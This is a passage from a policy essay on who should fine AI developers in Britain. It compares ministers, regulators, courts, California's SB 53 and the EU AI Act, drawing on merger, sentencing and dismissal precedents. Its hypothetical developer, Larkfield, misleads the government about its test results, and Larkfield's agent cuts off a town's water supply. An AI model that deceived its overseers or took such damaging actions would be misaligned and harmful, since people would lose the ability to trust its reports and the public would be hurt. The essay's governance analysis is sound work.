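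The Enterprise Act 2002 gave most merger decisions to two independent bodies, which later merged to form the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It also narrowed the test to whether a merger would substantially lessen competition, so these bodies could not weigh a factory closure against an export order. Economists are better than politicians at judging market shares and prices, so there was little reason to keep a minister in charge. It would be just as easy to let a regulator enforce a duty to report an AI incident within 24 hours. But if the duty were to keep models "acceptably safe", the regulator would have to decide how much risk the public should bear.

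Ministers could still intervene in mergers on listed public interest grounds. The list began with national security, and Parliament soon added media plurality, which is how the BSkyB bid reached Vince Cable. A minister could also intervene on an unlisted ground and ask Parliament to add it afterwards.

In September 2008 John Hutton, then business secretary, intervened in Lloyds TSB's agreed takeover of HBOS, a mortgage lender close to collapse. The prime minister, Gordon Brown, had encouraged the deal. The Office of Fair Trading found that the merger might substantially lessen competition in current accounts, mortgages and banking for small Scottish businesses, which would normally have led to a detailed inquiry. Instead, Parliament added the stability of the financial system to the public-interest grounds on which ministers can decide merger cases, and Hutton's successor, Peter Mandelson,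 cleared the deal. A group of Scottish objectors challenged his decision in the Competition Appeal Tribunal and lost. HBOS's losses helped push Lloyds into a rescue that left the government owning more than 40% of the bank.

Mandelson may have been right, because HBOS could have brought down other banks if it had failed that autumn. The public could at least see which expert finding he had overridden and why. But because the list of grounds was open, the government could add one for a deal it already wanted. If an AI Act gave a regulator the power to fine and let ministers step in only on listed grounds, the list could be closed, so that adding a ground would require a new Act. Parliament can pass one within days in a real emergency, as it did in February 2008 to nationalise the bank Northern Rock.

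The sentencing power moved for a different reason. Murder carries an automatic life sentence in England and Wales, and for decades the home secretary set the minimum term a prisoner had to serve. Judges only made recommendations. After two ten-year-old boys, Jon Venables and Robert Thompson, murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, the trial judge recommended eight years and the lord chief justice ten. The home secretary, Michael Howard, chose 15. He had received a petition with about 278,000 signatures and more than 20,000 coupons cut from *The Sun*.

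In *ex parte Venables* (1997) the House of Lords quashed Howard's decision, partly because he had taken this campaign into account. Lord Steyn compared the home secretary's task to a judge's and thought a minister doing it must ignore public clamour about the case. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a politician should not have set the boys' terms at all. The House of Lords applied the same principle to adults in *Anderson* (2002), holding that an independent tribunal should decide an individual's punishment. Judges in that case had recommended 15 years for a double murderer, and the home secretary had imposed 20.

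The Criminal Justice Act 2003 gave judges the job of setting minimum terms for murder. But the home secretary, David Blunkett, made sure the Act set starting points for them, including 15 years for many murders by adults and 30 for particularly serious ones. Average minimum terms rose from roughly 13 years to roughly 21 over the next decade. Politicians therefore still made sentences longer in general, even though they could no longer lengthen an individual offender's sentence.

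The attorney general can also ask the Court of Appeal to increase a sentence that seems unduly lenient, and any member of the public can ask the attorney general to do so. A similar right would be useful for AI fines, since no developer will appeal to have its own fine increased.

A fine for misleading the government is more like a criminal sentence than a merger decision, because it punishes past conduct. *Anderson* does not by itself rule out ministerial fines, since *Menarini* allows a body that is not a court to impose one if a court can then reconsider the whole case. Parliament could still divide the work as the 2003 Act does, with politicians setting the scale of fines and someone else applying it to Larkfield.

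### British proposals for a regulator

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning AISI into the regulator. A company would need a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 computing operations, and a data centre would need one if it could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. Companies would need a third kind of licence to build applications on a licensed model. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The plan calls this regulator independent but puts it under DSIT, the department that Burnham abolished, and does not specify who would appoint the board.

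Licensing would allow political interference at an earlier stage than fines do, because a minister with influence over the regulator could delay Larkfield's licence for months without anyone accusing the company of a breach. The data centre threshold is also low. About a hundred of the leading AI chips of 2023 could reach it, and a data centre running at exactly that speed would need more than three years to perform the 10^25 operations that trigger a training licence. The regulator might spend much of its time on universities and small hosting companies that could not train a frontier model.

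Lord Holmes's private member's bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024* (2023), would create an AI Authority to look for gaps between existing regulators, align their approaches and accredit independent auditors. The authority could not fine anyone itself. Ministers could create offences and penalties through regulations, if both Houses approved, and would have to decide later who imposed them. They could also change the authority's functions or dissolve it after a consultation and a vote in both Houses, so a government with a large majority could abolish a troublesome authority without passing an Act.

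The bill ran out of time in 2024, and Holmes reintroduced it in 2025. He was still pressing for legislation in February 2026, when he argued in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) that a voluntary, "wait and see" approach was no longer acceptable.

Lord Birt, a former head of the BBC, proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience. He told peers it was "preposterous" to suppose that 12 sector regulators could keep their knowledge of cyber threats up to date, according to Out-Law's *UK cabinet changes ‘could disrupt cyber security legislation’*. Lord Clement-Jones put the idea into an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The new office would replace every existing authority under the NIS Regulations, including the secretaries of state. If Larkfield's agent cut off a town's water, the office would decide the fine instead of the environment secretary. Ministers would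 keep the power to issue national security directions.

The amendment, in UK Parliament's list for July, leaves the secretary of state to set the office's membership, funding, governance and accountability through regulations. He or she would have to give Parliament a report on staff and money before the office started work. That might prevent the office from opening without the resources to do its job, but a minister could still write regulations that made the chair easy to dismiss.

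Two select committees want a body with stronger powers. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, proposes a statutory body that would cover every sector, test systems before they go on sale and withdraw risky ones (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, *AI & Human Rights*, 2026). The committee's six MPs and six peers were chaired by Alex Sobel, who had proposed the shutdown power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that would focus on the safety and security of advanced models.

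Opponents of a single regulator doubt that one body could understand so many uses of AI. Ludlam and colleagues warned that it might apply the same approach to hospitals and law firms. Stuart Davey, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Out-Law that a single cyber regulator could struggle with the number of incident reports, and that most sector regulators had spent eight years building their own teams. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, preferred that existing regulators apply common principles and balance them against their growth duties.

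These objections are strong for a bank's lending software or a hospital's scanner, but weaker for Larkfield's test results, because the energy and health regulators would have to examine the same model and could reach different conclusions. A specialist body could decide whether Larkfield had misled the government, while the health regulator dealt with a hospital that used the model carelessly.

Existing regulators are also short of money, and a regulator that cannot afford to investigate will be lenient even without pressure from ministers. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, and that they told MPs in February that resources were their greatest obstacle. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute compared the £10 million for developing regulators' AI capabilities with the £400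 million for AISI up to the end of the decade.

The government has rejected a single cyber regulator and, by the end of November, had not proposed one for AI. Burnham's four principles for an international agreement, published by the Prime Minister's Office, include checks on developers by independent experts but no body to penalise developers that fail them.

### Removing the person in charge

In January 2025 the British government forced out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Marcus Bokkerink, less than halfway through his five-year term. Ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth and thought he did not share that aim. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. The CMA was then investigating cloud computing, where Amazon is one of the two largest suppliers in Britain.

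Bokkerink formally stepped down, so no court had to consider whether ministers had legal grounds to dismiss him. There is also no evidence that ministers wanted to help a particular company. A separate group of independent members ran the CMA's cloud inquiry, and in July 2025 it recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. That arrangement would be worth copying for AI, so that the people who decide Larkfield's case have fixed terms and take no orders from the chair. But the CMA's leadership still decided whether to act on the recommendation, so a change of leadership could still affect which cases came next.

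The government also gave the CMA a "strategic steer" in 2025, asking it to support growth and investment. Governments can reasonably set a regulator's priorities in public. However, the CMA's other members had just seen what could happen to a chair whose priorities differed from the government's, so ministers could influence their decisions without contacting them about a case.

American presidents now have even more power over regulators. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He wrote to them that their service was "inconsistent with my administration’s priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of the dismissed members, Rebecca Slaughter,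 sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. The government took the case to the Supreme Court.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president must be able to dismiss FTC commissioners at will, overturning a precedent from 1935. The court reasoned that the constitution gives executive power to the president, and that an agency uses that power whenever it makes binding rules, decides cases or sues a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The same would very likely apply to a federal AI commission with the power to fine developers.

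On the same day, the court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. The dissenting judges asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. Their objection has some force, because a president has reasons to want a favourable decision about a company as well as a cut in interest rates.

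No British court could strike down an Act that protected a regulator's members from removal, so Parliament can still give them protection that Congress apparently cannot, though it can also repeal it. A minister who wanted to remove the chair of an AI regulator would need either legal grounds or a new Act, unless the chair agreed to leave quietly, as Bokkerink did. An Act could make a quiet departure harder by requiring the chair to tell a select committee why they were leaving early and whether a minister had asked them to.

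The Congressional Research Service listed other protections that might survive the ruling, including a minimum number of members for any decision and a requirement for votes from both parties. A minimum could backfire in Britain, where ministers usually appoint the members. If an AI regulator needed five members to impose a fine, a minister could protect Larkfield by leaving one seat vacant. Letting the remaining members decide would be safer.

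### Asking a court to impose the penalty

In California, a judge decides the fine under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

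Only the state's attorney general can sue for this penalty, and must persuade a court that the developer broke the law. The judge sets the amount, so a politician cannot impose a vindictive fine alone. But the attorney general is elected, raises money for campaigns and may want to become governor. They could gain politically from suing an unpopular technology company or from leaving a generous employer alone. Judges can reject weak cases, but they cannot act when the attorney general chooses not to sue, even if the case is strong.

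The attorney general also has other business with the same companies. In October 2025 Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring plan, after negotiating promises about safety and its charitable mission. He also announced that OpenAI had committed to staying in California. Supervising a charity's assets is part of Bonta's job, but he had made an agreement with a company that he might later have to sue under SB 53.

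Having an independent judge decide penalties under a state AI law offers no protection if the federal government gets the law struck down. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The penalty is also very small. One million dollars is about £750,000, or less than 0.004% of Larkfield's turnover. If complying cost £20 million, as in the earlier example, a company that cared only about money would ignore the rule even if it were certain to be caught. Bad publicity would add to the cost, and several violations could increase the total, but it would take 27 maximum penalties to exceed £20 million.

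British courts can impose much larger penalties. In July 2021 a judge fined Southern Water £90 million for dumping sewage, after the Environment Agency prosecuted it and the company pleaded guilty. The judge gave reasons in open court and followed published guidelines, and the company could appeal. But the offences had ended in 2015, more than five years earlier, and Larkfield might have replaced its agent ten times in that period. Prosecutors must also prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Parliament could create a civil penalty with a lower standard of proof, which would be closer to the Californian approach.

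Even if a court decided the penalty, a secretary of state who could sue Larkfield would still choose the target. The attorney general for England and Wales is also a member of the government, so having an independent prosecutor or regulator bring the case would reduce that problem. Whoever brought the case would also need the power to demand documents before going to court, since a judge cannot fine Larkfield without evidence.

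### The European Union's procedure

The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office does the technical work. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell how firmly it will use the power.

Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. But the Commission does not have to open a case, and Article 90 does not require it to publish reasons for doing nothing.

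If it does act, the Commission can first demand documents. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company has complied, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The office can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield that would be £600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the main rules or for refusing access, but only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Before deciding, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The amount depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the Commission must take account of commitments the company made under a code of practice.

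The EU's courts can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, as they already can in competition cases. In 2022 the General Court rejected part of the Commission's case about Google's Android software and cut the fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. A developer therefore gets the full review that *Menarini* requires. But the courts cannot use this power if the Commission never opens a case.

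### Trade pressure on the Commission

The Commission is less independent than the EU's courts. National governments nominate its 27 members, who take major decisions together and also negotiate trade and promote European industry. One commissioner may want to fine an American developer while another is trying to reduce American tariffs.

In September 2025, the European Commission planned to announce a fine on Google for favouring its own services in online advertising. According to press reports, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected while the EU was waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. The Commission announced a fine of €2.95 billion a few days later, on 5 September. President Trump called it unfair and threatened a trade investigation that could lead to new tariffs.

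The delay did little to help Google, and the fine was one of the Commission's largest. The terms are harder to judge. In 2023 the Commission had taken the preliminary view that Google would have to sell part of its advertising business, but in 2025 it gave the company 60 days to propose a remedy first. An American judge was about to consider breaking up the same business, which was a good reason to wait, though critics could see the decision as a concession to Washington.

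Three months later the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million. It found that X's blue tick misled users about whose accounts were verified, and that the company gave the public too little information about advertisements and researchers too little access to data. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised the expected fine the day before. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on the American people.

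Whether the Commission's fine on X was lenient depends partly on which companies' turnover counts. The law allowed a fine of up to 6% of annual turnover. If X's annual revenue was around $3 billion, as outside estimates suggested, the fine was more than two-thirds of the maximum. If the Commission could also have counted Musk's other companies, the fine was a small fraction of the maximum. The Commission said it based the amount on the nature, seriousness and duration of the breaches, so outsiders cannot work out the calculation from turnover figures.

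Later that December, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law behind the fine, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The head of a British AI regulator could also be barred, and legal protection from dismissal by a British minister would not prevent it.

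The Commission went ahead with both fines, which is some evidence that it can resist threats. It also regulates a market of about 450 million people, whereas Britain has fewer than 70 million and more to lose if a developer withholds a model. A British regulator would have to rely more on the government being unable to overrule it, which is the form of credible commitment discussed earlier.

Britain would need a treaty with the EU to give its penalty decisions to the Commission, and Parliament would have to accept decisions by a body in which Britain has no member. More realistically, Britain could let the EU punish developers that sell the same model in both markets, and share AISI's evidence where the law and developers' agreements allow. British customers would benefit if Larkfield improved its safety tests to satisfy the Commission, but the Commission would have little reason to punish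 Larkfield for cutting off the water in one English town. According to IT Pro, Narayan argued in October that if the British state could not control the technologies the country depends on, neither could its people. The argument applies to relying on European enforcement as well as on American companies.

### Cost, speed and accountability

An AI regulator covering only a few developers need not be expensive. If it employed 60 people at an average cost of £120,000 each, it would cost £7.2 million a year. Split between six developers, that would be £1.2 million each, which Larkfield earns in about half an hour. It would be harder to hire people who understand frontier models, because developers pay far more than the public sector and a new regulator would compete with AISI for the same specialists.

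A broad regulator would cost much more. In 2023 the National Audit Office reported that Ofcom expected to spend about £169 million by spring 2025 on preparing for and introducing online safety regulation, which covers many thousands of internet services. ControlAI's proposed licences for data centres and applications would also widen an AI regulator's remit and raise its costs.

The Online Safety Act also gives an idea of how long it takes to start issuing penalties under a new law. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, the first main duties became enforceable in March 2025, and Ofcom imposed its first fine under the Act in October 2025. That took two years even though Ofcom already existed. If Parliament passed an AI Act in late 2027, a similar timetable would put the first fine in late 2029, and a new regulator would probably need longer. An Office for Cyber Resilience would have to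 take over from 12 authorities while they were introducing the new cyber rules, which Out-Law expected to stretch into 2029 even without a handover.

Once a body is working, the time for a case depends on what it has to prove.

| Case | Decision-maker | Start | Fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Water, sewage | Criminal court | Offences ended in 2015 | £90m, July 2021 | More than five years after the last offence |
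| Google, online advertising | European Commission | Investigation opened June 2021 | €2.95bn, September 2025 | Just over four years |
| X, transparency | European Commission | Investigation opened December 2023 | €120m, December 2025 | Two years |
| 4chan, refusal to give information | Ofcom | Investigation opened June 2025 | £20,000, October 2025 | Four months |

Ofcom's case against 4chan, an American message board, was fast because Ofcom only had to show that 4chan had not answered a formal request. A similar offence for AI developers would let a regulator act quickly against Larkfield for withholding its logs, without waiting for the investigation into the incident to finish. Collecting the fine could take longer. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay, and the company sued Ofcom in an American court.

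A minister could start work sooner than a new regulator, but a contested case would take about as long whoever decided it. Parliament could avoid some of the delay in setting up a regulator by putting a small AI unit, with its own budget and decision-makers on fixed terms, inside Ofcom or another existing regulator.

Each alternative is accountable in a different way. MPs can question the head of a British regulator, and a tribunal can correct the regulator's fines. Voters can remove California's attorney general, which makes the office directly accountable but also creates the electoral motive. A judge gives reasons in public but does not have to explain to MPs why nobody brought a case. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, where Britain no longer has members.

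If a British regulator decided penalties, ministers would still answer to MPs for the rules and the regulator's budget. MPs could ask the regulator to explain how it reached a particular fine after any appeal had ended. They should also be able to ask about cases it closed without a fine, since even a regulator independent of ministers can be too friendly to the companies it supervises.
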